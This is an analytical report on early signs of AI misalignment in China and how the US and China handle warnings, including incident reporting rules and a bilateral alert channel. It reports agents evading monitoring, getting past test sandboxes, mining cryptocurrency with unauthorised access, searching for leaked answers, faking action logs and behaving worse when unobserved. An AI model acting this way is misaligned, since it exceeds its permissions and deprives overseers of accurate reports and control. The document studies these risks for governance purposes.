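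## Early signs of AI misalignment in China

Chinese developers and researchers have published several accounts of AI systems that lied, behaved worse when told nobody was watching, or tried to get around limits set by their developers. The known cases did little damage. Most became public through technical papers, not because an outside victim raised the alarm or a lawsuit brought out the details, as happened after the break-in at Hugging Face.

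### Tests at the Shanghai AI Lab

The Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, tested eight Chinese models, nine American ones and one French one for *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The researchers looked for seven kinds of danger, from hacking to deception. They used a green zone for models fit for routine use, a yellow zone for those that needed stronger safeguards, and a red zone for those that should not be developed or used further. They put no model in the red zone.

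The honesty test compared two answers from each model on the same matter. The first was to a neutral question, which established what the model treated as true, and the second was given in a situation where the model had a reason to lie. The honesty score is the share of cases in which the two answers matched, excluding those where the model gave no clear answer. A model that is wrong about the facts but repeats its error under pressure therefore counts as honest.

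| Model | Developer | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Anthropic (US) | 94% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI (US) | 79% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba (China) | 64% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI (US) | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google (US) | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China) | 45% |

The Chinese models scored 45 to 64 percent and the American models 49 to 94 percent. The laboratory also reported that about 83 percent of the models lied under pressure, but that figure is hard to interpret because every model contradicted itself at least sometimes.

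A more worrying result came from another experiment, in which the researchers tried to trick models into giving harmful answers and told them either that someone was monitoring their replies or that nobody was. In single-message attempts, DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers about 13 percent of the time when told it was monitored and about 35 percent when told it was not. No other model's rate changed by more than about five percentage points. A model that behaves well only when it expects monitoring may pass a safety test and still be unsafe in use.

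The laboratory nevertheless put every model in the green zone for the danger this experiment measured, so its thresholds seem generous. Its conclusions on deception are also inconsistent. The summary places some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, in the yellow zone, but the chapter on deception concludes that every model passed the honesty threshold and almost all passed a second threshold, for hiding their abilities. The researchers told the models to score badly in the test for hidden abilities, so a poor result may show obedience rather than deceit.

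Still, a state-backed laboratory published figures that made China's best-known models look less honest than some American rivals. Foreign researchers could have run the same tests on these already public models, so Beijing had little to gain from suppressing the results. The laboratory covered deception again in version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026).

Safety tests may be getting less reliable. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, some Chinese models can tell when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Researchers have found the same ability in American models.

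### Misbehaviour that developers reported themselves

The most detailed Chinese account of a warning sign is in *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team at the technology company Alibaba about building AI agents. It describes the training of ROME, an agent that writes and runs code. Early one morning, Alibaba's firewall reported a burst of suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. Staff first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder. When the alerts kept coming at irregular intervals, they compared the times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with periods when the agent was running code.

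The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its instructions or necessary for its tasks. The team searched the rest of its records for similar behaviour and sorted what it found into categories. It then created training exercises designed to elicit unsafe shortcuts from the agent, along with examples of the same work done safely.

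Alibaba's account of these events omits when the alerts came, how much computing power the agent diverted and whether the company told any authority. It also relies on the word of the developers, who may have been glad for readers to learn how resourceful their agent was. But they described the behaviour as hazardous and wrote that today's models "remain markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability".

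*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), a paper about the computer systems on which DeepSeek trains its agents, reports that some agents searched for leaked answers instead of solving their tasks. After the company's engineers restricted access, one agent tried to get round the restriction and damaged a file system badly enough to force a shutdown. The engineers distinguished such cases from mistakes in which an agent crashed a machine without trying to evade anything. They conceded that no single mechanism could prevent all the misbehaviour.

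These developers do not seem to have feared punishment for reporting a fault, whereas the doctors in Wuhan had reason to fear it. This is probably partly because the faults harmed nobody outside the companies and appeared in papers that few people except engineers would read. Alibaba and DeepSeek also had a reason to publish, since technical papers help a company attract researchers. It is much less certain that either company would be as frank about an agent that had injured people or embarrassed the government.

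### Kimi K3 and open weights

In August 2026 Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity start-up, reported that Kimi K3, a model made by the Beijing company Moonshot, had found a way onto the public internet during a test. Frontier Security had expected the test to prevent this. K3 looked online for the solutions to its exercises and did not attack anyone.

Frontier Security ran the test using free software that the British government's AI Security Institute had written, but the Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) described the test environment as belonging to the institute. The institute called the firm's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users must configure the software themselves, according to *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026).

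Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, accepted that the test had a leak but argued that K3 lacked internal restraint because it used the leak. That is a reasonable suspicion, but models from OpenAI and Anthropic have also broken out of tests, and some went on to attack real companies. To show that K3 is worse, someone would have to run American models through the same test. Moonshot did not immediately comment.

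K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone with powerful enough computers can download and run it. Outsiders can study it without Moonshot's permission, and rival teams can repeat a disputed test. By contrast, even the researchers OpenAI invited in could not run the model behind the Hugging Face break-in. Governments also examine Chinese models. In July, British and American government institutes jointly published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

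Open weights partly make up for the scarcity of independent scrutiny inside China, because foreign laboratories can test the models and publish findings that a Chinese newspaper might not. But outsiders can examine only the finished model, and ROME and DeepSeek's agents misbehaved during training, when only the companies could observe them. Some Chinese models are also closed, including Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's largest model of 2025.

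Releasing a model openly also makes it harder to correct. A company can repair or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. Those people can also remove the safeguards the developer built in.

### Who must report to whom

China has no known reporting system designed for AI misalignment. The closest equivalent is the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* (translated by CBL Translations), which took effect on November 1, 2025. The rules apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China, or provides services through one. They cover events that harm networks, systems or data and have a negative effect on the country, society or the economy. Causes include software defects as well as attacks (DLA Piper, 2025), so damage to a computer system by an AI agent could qualify as an incident.

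China's deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents are much shorter than the 15 days California gives AI developers. According to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell the police and the department that oversees them. Other companies have four hours to tell the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. That office must pass the most serious cases to Beijing within another hour.

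Only incidents large enough to reach at least one of the figures in a row have to be reported this quickly.

| Level | Shutdown of a critical system | People whose data is lost | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively major | 10 minutes | 1 million | 5 million yuan ($700,000) |
| Major | 1 hour | 10 million | 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) |
| Particularly major | 6 hours | 100 million | 100 million yuan ($14 million) |

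ROME's behaviour probably fell below all these thresholds, and so would an agent breaking into another company and copying a few passwords. Officials have some discretion because the rules also cover other serious threats to national security, social order or the public interest. But the rules, like California's, address harm that has already happened.

Within 30 days of resolving an incident, a company must also submit a review of what caused it and who was responsible. Companies that hide an incident with serious consequences face heavier penalties, while those that took precautions and reported promptly may escape punishment. China's aviation rules also punish failure to report, but flight recorders can expose a pilot who keeps quiet. An AI company, however, usually controls the only records of what its agents did during training.

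Most companies' reports reach Beijing through a provincial office, as reports of infectious disease did before 2004. A provincial government proud of a local AI company might be tempted to hold back a report, though the one-hour limit leaves less time to delay.

These reports go to officials, and Mayer Brown's summary of the rules mentions no duty to publish anything or to warn other developers. California's reports are confidential too, but reporters, state prosecutors and victims in California have other ways to make a case public.

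### Safety documents

When the largest American developers release a major model, they publish a system card describing the tests they ran, often including tests for deception, and the worst behaviour they saw. California's SB 53 now requires some of this disclosure, but OpenAI's late disclosure of its agents' early misbehaviour shows that companies can still withhold information.

Chinese AI companies have promised to work on safety but publish less about possible misalignment. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for dangers and be more open about the results. In September 2025, eight months after releasing its R1 model, DeepSeek published a paper on it in *Nature* that included a safety evaluation. The evaluation dealt mainly with harmful answers and tricks for obtaining them, and much less with whether the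 model might pursue aims of its own.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against dangerous AI, graded seven developers on safety. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. Two American companies, Meta and xAI, received a D, and two Chinese ones, DeepSeek and Zhipu, an F. The grades depend heavily on what companies publish, so they measure openness better than safety. The gap in grades between the best and worst American companies was wider than the gap between the worst American companies and the Chinese ones.

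ROME's cryptocurrency mining and the shutdown at DeepSeek were at least as revealing as many of the findings in system cards. But Alibaba and DeepSeek reported them in engineering papers, with no fixed schedule or standard format. When another Chinese company reports no such incident, readers cannot tell whether none occurred or the company chose not to disclose it.

### Principles and binding rules

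Chinese officials have been writing about the risk of losing control of AI since at least 2024. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the idea through several documents. In September 2024, a safety framework issued under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) warned that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. A revised version a year later added that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence before doing so, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the CAC's website linked the principle to threats to human survival.

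In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". Two months earlier, the CAC and other bodies had issued guidelines for AI agents that told developers to get better at noticing, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour. The agencies listed "operational loss of control" as a risk and said that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

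These documents show official concern, but Chinese guidelines and frameworks normally set a direction and carry no penalties of their own. A senior diplomat told a United Nations meeting in August that the government was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, which suggests that a general law was still some way off. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but does not specify how developers should handle a model that disobeys them.

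China's binding rules on AI mostly concern content. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the public have had to follow interim measures, and many services need a security assessment before launch. The technical standard for these assessments requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, on subjects from subverting the state to discrimination. The Next Web points out that a model could recognise the assessment, pass it and behave differently afterwards.

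The 2023 measures do not cover AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public, so they would not have applied to the training in which ROME and DeepSeek's agents misbehaved. The American bill that would require approval before release has the same gap.

In the first phase of a 2025 campaign, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products for offences such as operating without registration or helping users make fake images of people. There appears to be no published case in which China penalised a company because its AI system escaped the company's control. The United States had no prominent case of this kind either until California sued OpenAI in November 2026.

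China also relies less than the United States on outside inspectors. Under its standards, developers may commission safety assessments from other organisations, and outside researchers are expected to test open models. According to The Straits Times, China has not proposed stationing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has urged.

### The party's fear of losing power

A ruling party could have strong reasons of its own to keep AI under control. Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, made this argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. Shih thinks China's leaders are very afraid that an outsider or a rival within the Communist Party could use AI to take power from it. He thinks they therefore want to be able to stop everything if necessary, and consider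 this ability as important as the technology itself. His evidence includes a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier responsible for science and technology, who said China could not go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes were.

Shih contrasts this with the United States, where private companies mostly race to build more powerful AI. Xi could also have an order to stop carried out quickly. He heads many policymaking groups, and Shih says the lower-ranking officials in them would not dare to disagree with him.

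But Shih describes a fear of people who misuse AI, and a misaligned system is dangerous even when all its users are loyal. The same controls could work in both cases if leaders knew when to use them. They would need accurate reports from companies and officials, which a leader nobody contradicts is less likely to get. According to Shih, experts do brief the leadership and answer unscripted questions, but they can pass on only what the companies have revealed.

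The same fear could also weaken the search for faults. Shih says that the party has repeatedly chosen worse policies to keep power, even when people died as a result, and that it would resist having more independent scientists. Independent scientists are best placed to find signs of misalignment that a company has missed or hidden.

Open weights are hard to reconcile with Shih's argument. A party that insisted on being able to stop every AI system would be unlikely to let its companies give away models that nobody can switch off. Perhaps the leaders do not yet consider these models powerful enough to threaten them, or perhaps they think the commercial and diplomatic benefits are worth the risk. If the first explanation is right, they may restrict open releases as models improve.

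Beijing also wants AI to spread quickly. In August 2025 the State Council set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A state-backed fund set up that January has 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion, to invest in the industry. Local officials who have to meet adoption targets may not welcome reports that agents misbehave. Shih himself says that Xi cares about technology mainly because he wants to win a contest with the United States.

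This rivalry affects how China responds to American warnings. After Anthropic called for slower AI development in September 2026, Global Times, a newspaper run by the Communist Party, attacked the idea as a Cold War tactic. The paper often takes a harsher line than Chinese diplomats, so its attack did not necessarily reflect government policy. But Chinese officials have some reason to be suspicious, because the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips and a pause could preserve the American lead. On September 13 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. President Trump has also dismissed warnings of disaster to protect the American lead, according to The Straits Times.

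## Whether the historical record carries over to AI

The known cases of AI misbehaviour in the United States and China have done little damage, so predictions of how either country would handle a serious danger have to rely largely on the record of older technologies. The best-known of these predictions is that a catastrophe is more likely to come from China.

### The argument that China is the greater danger

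Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then researchers at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), made this argument in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), a *Foreign Affairs* article. They began with Chernobyl, writing that few people early in the Cold War could have imagined that its worst nuclear catastrophe would happen at an obscure power station. They attributed the accident to a failure of simple safety measures, made worse by authoritarian mismanagement, and warned that China's haste had invited disaster before.

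They gave more reasons in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*. They said China has a loose safety culture, and that its government handles crises badly and then suppresses the memory of them, which they call "disaster amnesia". About 80 percent of Chinese people are more hopeful than worried about AI, compared with about 35 percent of Americans. Kelley did not expect this optimism to fade, because the Chinese media do not examine past failures. Kelley also said whistleblowers have almost no protection and little chance of reaching the public, and cited the people who raised the alarm about SARS, COVID-19 and the spread of HIV through contaminated blood in the 1990s.

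Drexel repeated the claim with Caleb Withers in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which calls the "outsized likelihood" of an AI catastrophe starting in China perhaps the least appreciated feature of the problem. They attributed the risk to the Communist Party's drive to speed up AI, its record in past crises and its censorship of news about accidents.

### Replies

The prediction depends heavily on the choice of cases. Jeffrey Ding answers it by saying that China has built a remarkable safety record in aviation and nuclear power. In the interview, Drexel cites COVID-19 and He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had helped create gene-edited babies. Neither Drexel nor Kelley mentions China's airlines, which became safer with little help from the press.

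Part of the argument is also out of date. In 2023 Kelley found relatively few people in China warning about AI, and wondered whether the government's interest in safety standards was only for show. Official Chinese documents have discussed loss of control since 2024, but China's binding AI rules still mostly concern content.

The risk from a country also depends on how many powerful systems it builds. American companies made all the models known to have broken into other organisations' computers in 2026. These companies have the most capable models and disclose more about them, so the record does not show that they are more careless. But a careful country can still be the likelier source of an accident if it has the most dangerous technology.

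In *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), CNAS later applied the Chernobyl comparison to its own country and criticised reported plans to dismantle the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute survived under a new name, and in July 2026 it helped assess the Chinese model Kimi K3.

An online discussion, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, compares the Chinese Communist Party and the US government as owners of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. One participant argued that the world would be less likely to hear of warning signs in China, because the state controls the media. Another replied that leading AI companies publish little wherever they are, which makes them "equally opaque". That reply has become less convincing, because in 2026 a victim, a state prosecutor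 and outside evaluators all revealed information about OpenAI's agents, and nobody is known to have done the same for a Chinese company.

China may nevertheless be more willing to stop a dangerous system once its leaders know about it. If Victor Shih is right that the party fears anything that could take power from it, an AI system that escaped human control would be an obvious threat. Beijing has already put other goals ahead of faster AI development. It discouraged companies from buying advanced American chips so that Chinese chipmakers could grow, and it publicised court rulings that protect workers whose jobs AI could do. However, neither policy concerned safety, and the first should strengthen Chinese AI in the long run.

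The American government has left most such decisions to companies. In *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, Brown (2026) quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said that government reviews of new models are voluntary, although the administration reserves the right to intervene. "It is the people at the labs who have to accept responsibility," Bessent said.

China's difficulty is getting warnings to its leaders. A worried employee there could tell a manager or a party official, but could not safely tell the public. The warning would then reach leaders only if officials passed it on, and they may not want to delay a national priority. Posting more officials inside AI companies would help only if those officials expected to be thanked for reporting problems. An American employee whose managers will not listen can go to a newspaper, a state attorney general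 or a member of Congress, though the employee might lose their job for it.

### How AI differs from earlier technologies

Fallout and infectious diseases soon cross borders whatever a government does, as Chernobyl and COVID-19 showed, but a sign of misalignment can stay on one company's computers indefinitely. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of its agents' misbehaviour in May 2026, and the company did not disclose them until August. Foreigners are therefore less likely to expose an AI failure than they were to expose Chernobyl. American reporters also can't investigate a failure they have no reason to suspect.

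The signs of an AI failure are also harder to interpret, because no test can reliably establish what a model is trying to do in the way a laboratory test can confirm anthrax. When Kimi K3 reached the internet during a test, the firm running the test and the British institute that wrote the software disagreed about how much the model was to blame. A company with a deadline can choose the more comfortable explanation, as Babcock & Wilcox's training department did after the incident at Davis-Besse.

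Unlike a reactor, which does not falsify its own gauges, a capable AI system may hide evidence of a failure. Some of OpenAI's agents faked records of their actions, and DeepSeek-R1 gave more harmful answers when told that nobody was monitoring it. This weakens the method that has worked best in China, which is to rely on instruments that people with a reason to lie cannot alter. An AI system might tamper with the monitor or behave well whenever it detects one, a problem that American companies also face.

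Private companies hold most of the knowledge about advanced AI in both the United States and China, so Babcock & Wilcox and Boeing are closer precedents in this respect than the Soviet ministries behind Chernobyl. Both companies failed to act in time on dangers that their own engineers had noticed. A Chinese AI company has an extra reason to hide bad news, because it must fear the party, but the commercial reasons are much the same in both countries.

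Governments learned much of what they know about managing earlier technologies after a disaster. American power companies founded their inspection institute after Three Mile Island, and China built its disease reporting network after SARS. The *Catalyzing Crisis* report distinguishes a catastrophe, which at first overwhelms a state but leaves it able to recover, from an existential disaster, which ends in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. After an AI catastrophe, courts, reporters and commissions of inquiry could still help a democracy to learn. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, they might have no chance to use those lessons. Only the response to earlier warnings would matter, and the American advantage there was much smaller. Both the American and Soviet nuclear industries failed to act on written warnings before their accidents.

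A secret American government AI project would give up some of democracy's advantages. The first participant in the online discussion conceded that the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb in secret, was an exception to American openness. Later military programmes in Britain and the United States also hid embarrassing findings from the public for decades. If Washington took over the most advanced AI work, it would probably classify much of it, and journalists and outside evaluators would lose most of their access. Officials could halt a test more easily, because they would no longer need a company's consent or a court order. Congress and the voters could still remove those in charge, but they would know less about the project.

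### Three chances multiplied together

A simple model shows how an open state and a decisive one can do equally well. To stop a danger, someone has to detect it, the news has to reach a person with the authority to stop it, and that person has to act. The chance of all three is

chance of stopping the danger = D × R × A

where D is the chance of detection, R is the chance that the news gets through once someone has detected the danger, and A is the chance that the person in authority acts on the news. The numbers below are invented and do not estimate the performance of any real country.

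| | Detection (D) | News gets through (R) | Authority acts (A) | Danger stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open state | 60% | 80% | 50% | 24% |
| Decisive state | 60% | 50% | 80% | 24% |

Both states fail about three times in four, even though every step has at least an even chance of success. Each would gain most by improving its weaker step. If the open state raised its chance of acting from 50 to 60 percent, its overall chance of success would rise to about 29 percent. Improving its already good reporting by ten points would raise it only to 27 percent. The decisive state would gain more from better reporting.

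An open state can have a high R even if none of its channels for warnings is reliable. Suppose managers, a regulator and the press each have a 40 percent chance of getting a warning to someone with authority. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, so at least one succeeds about 78 percent of the time. A state with only one of these channels would have a 40 percent chance. But the three are not independent if they all rely on the same few employees to speak first, which may well be the case at an AI company.

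The steps in the table can also affect one another. A ruler who punishes people for every failure may raise A, but only by lowering R, since staff learn to keep quiet. Moving AI work into a secret state project could have a similar effect. If the open state's R fell from 80 to 50 percent while its A rose from 50 to 60, its total would drop from 24 to 18 percent.

A state can stop only the dangers it detects. If AI systems hid their behaviour so well that D fell to 10 percent, each state would stop only 4 percent of dangers. Even with perfect reporting and an immediate response, neither could stop more than 10 percent.

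### When it matters which country leads

Which country leads in AI matters for safety only if that country's response can change the outcome. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. If it turns out to be easy, systems will be safe even where officials ignore warnings. Another participant in the *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* discussion pointed out that if alignment is impossible, it does not matter which country builds the system.

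Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one country would stop a danger 40 percent of the time and its rival 20 percent. The benefit of having the better country in the lead is this 20-point difference multiplied by the chance that the response decides the outcome.

| How hard alignment is | Safe whatever anyone does | Response decides | Unsafe whatever anyone does | Benefit of the better leader |
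|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably easy | 90% | 5% | 5% | 1 point |
| Uncertain | 30% | 40% | 30% | 8 points |
| Probably impossible | 5% | 5% | 90% | 1 point |

Someone who is confident that alignment is easy, or that it is hopeless, has little reason to compare how the two governments handle warnings. That person might still care which country leads, because a government could misuse a powerful system that it did control.

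The country that leads in AI may not be the only one with a given system for long. The participant who mentioned the Manhattan Project thought a realistic choice was often between an American lead over China of three to six months and one of six to twelve months. Stopping a dangerous system in one country achieves little if the other builds the same one half a year later.

With the first table's numbers, the chance that both states independently find and stop the same danger is 24 percent of 24 percent, or about 6 percent. The open state could also find and stop the danger first, then warn the leaders of the decisive state. If they believe the warning, they only have to act, and the chance that both states stop the danger rises to 24 percent of 80 percent, or about 19 percent. If they believe it only half the time, and otherwise have to find the danger themselves, the chance is about 12 percent.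 In this example, a trusted warning raises the chance more than any ten-point improvement within one country.

### The US–China incident channel

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to create a way of warning each other about AI incidents. According to The Wire China, American media reported that unexpected behaviour by AI systems was on the agenda when President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on September 20. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the governments were considering a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

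Trump and Xi agreed to the plan at the White House later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the news site ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' announcements, which promise a "bilateral communication channel" in almost the same words. The American announcement calls AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

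These questions remained open in November. In early October, Bessent still described the notification process as something he planned to propose, according to Brown. On November 10 he said the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel and he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He gave no start date and did not explain how the alerts would work (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)), but Trump gave no details.

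The channel may be better suited to preventing a war than to sharing early signs of misalignment. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a scenario in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, and Washington or Beijing has minutes to decide whether the other has attacked. A direct line would help then, because both governments would know something had happened and would urgently want an explanation. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But a government cannot tell the other about a harmless incident that a company has not reported to it. Neither US federal law nor California law required OpenAI to report even the attack on Hugging Face.

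Instruments in neighbouring countries can show whether a state has broken the 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents. The United States and China have announced no similar duty to report AI incidents, and neither could easily tell if the other hid one.

The United States and China both have reasons to withhold reports of AI failures, which could show a rival how advanced a country's models are or how to attack them. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged AI safeguards at the September summit while Trump resisted curbs. Trump said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, which gave Beijing another reason to suspect that American safety proposals are meant to hold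 it back.

Still, an incident can make a government more willing to talk. Bessent told Axios that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic, and that this helped convince Beijing how powerful the technology was. This is an American official's account of Chinese thinking, but it is plausible because the leak harmed China itself.

### Spying and sharing between companies

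Drexel suggested in Webster's interview that the United States find ways to monitor dangerous work in Chinese AI laboratories, as it has monitored some of China's nuclear, biological and space activities. Such monitoring has a mixed record, since American intelligence was right about Sverdlovsk but missed Chernobyl. AI would probably be harder to monitor because satellite images of a data centre do not show how the models inside behave. Spies or intercepted messages might reveal more, but China would become even less willing to share information voluntarily if it discovered the spying.

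AI companies could also warn one another in confidence, as nuclear operators do through their international association. They have good reason to fear one another's mistakes because, like nuclear operators, they seem to share a reputation. CNAS argued in 2025 that one large AI disaster could destroy public trust in the technology. It cited an analysis that associated Three Mile Island with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide, though rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand also contributed to the fall.

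AI companies also have more to lose by helping one another. They compete for customers, unlike most American power companies in 1979, which served separate areas, and a full account of a failure could reveal how a company trains its models. Still, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and two years later its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The members that signed were all American, however. Lim and Kok mention American accusations that Chinese companies have stolen AI technology, which would make it difficult to admit Chinese members.

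People in both countries can read published research without any such agreement. Alibaba's paper on ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency during training, gave every developer who read it a reason to check their own agents for unexplained network traffic, but Alibaba alone chose what to include in the paper.
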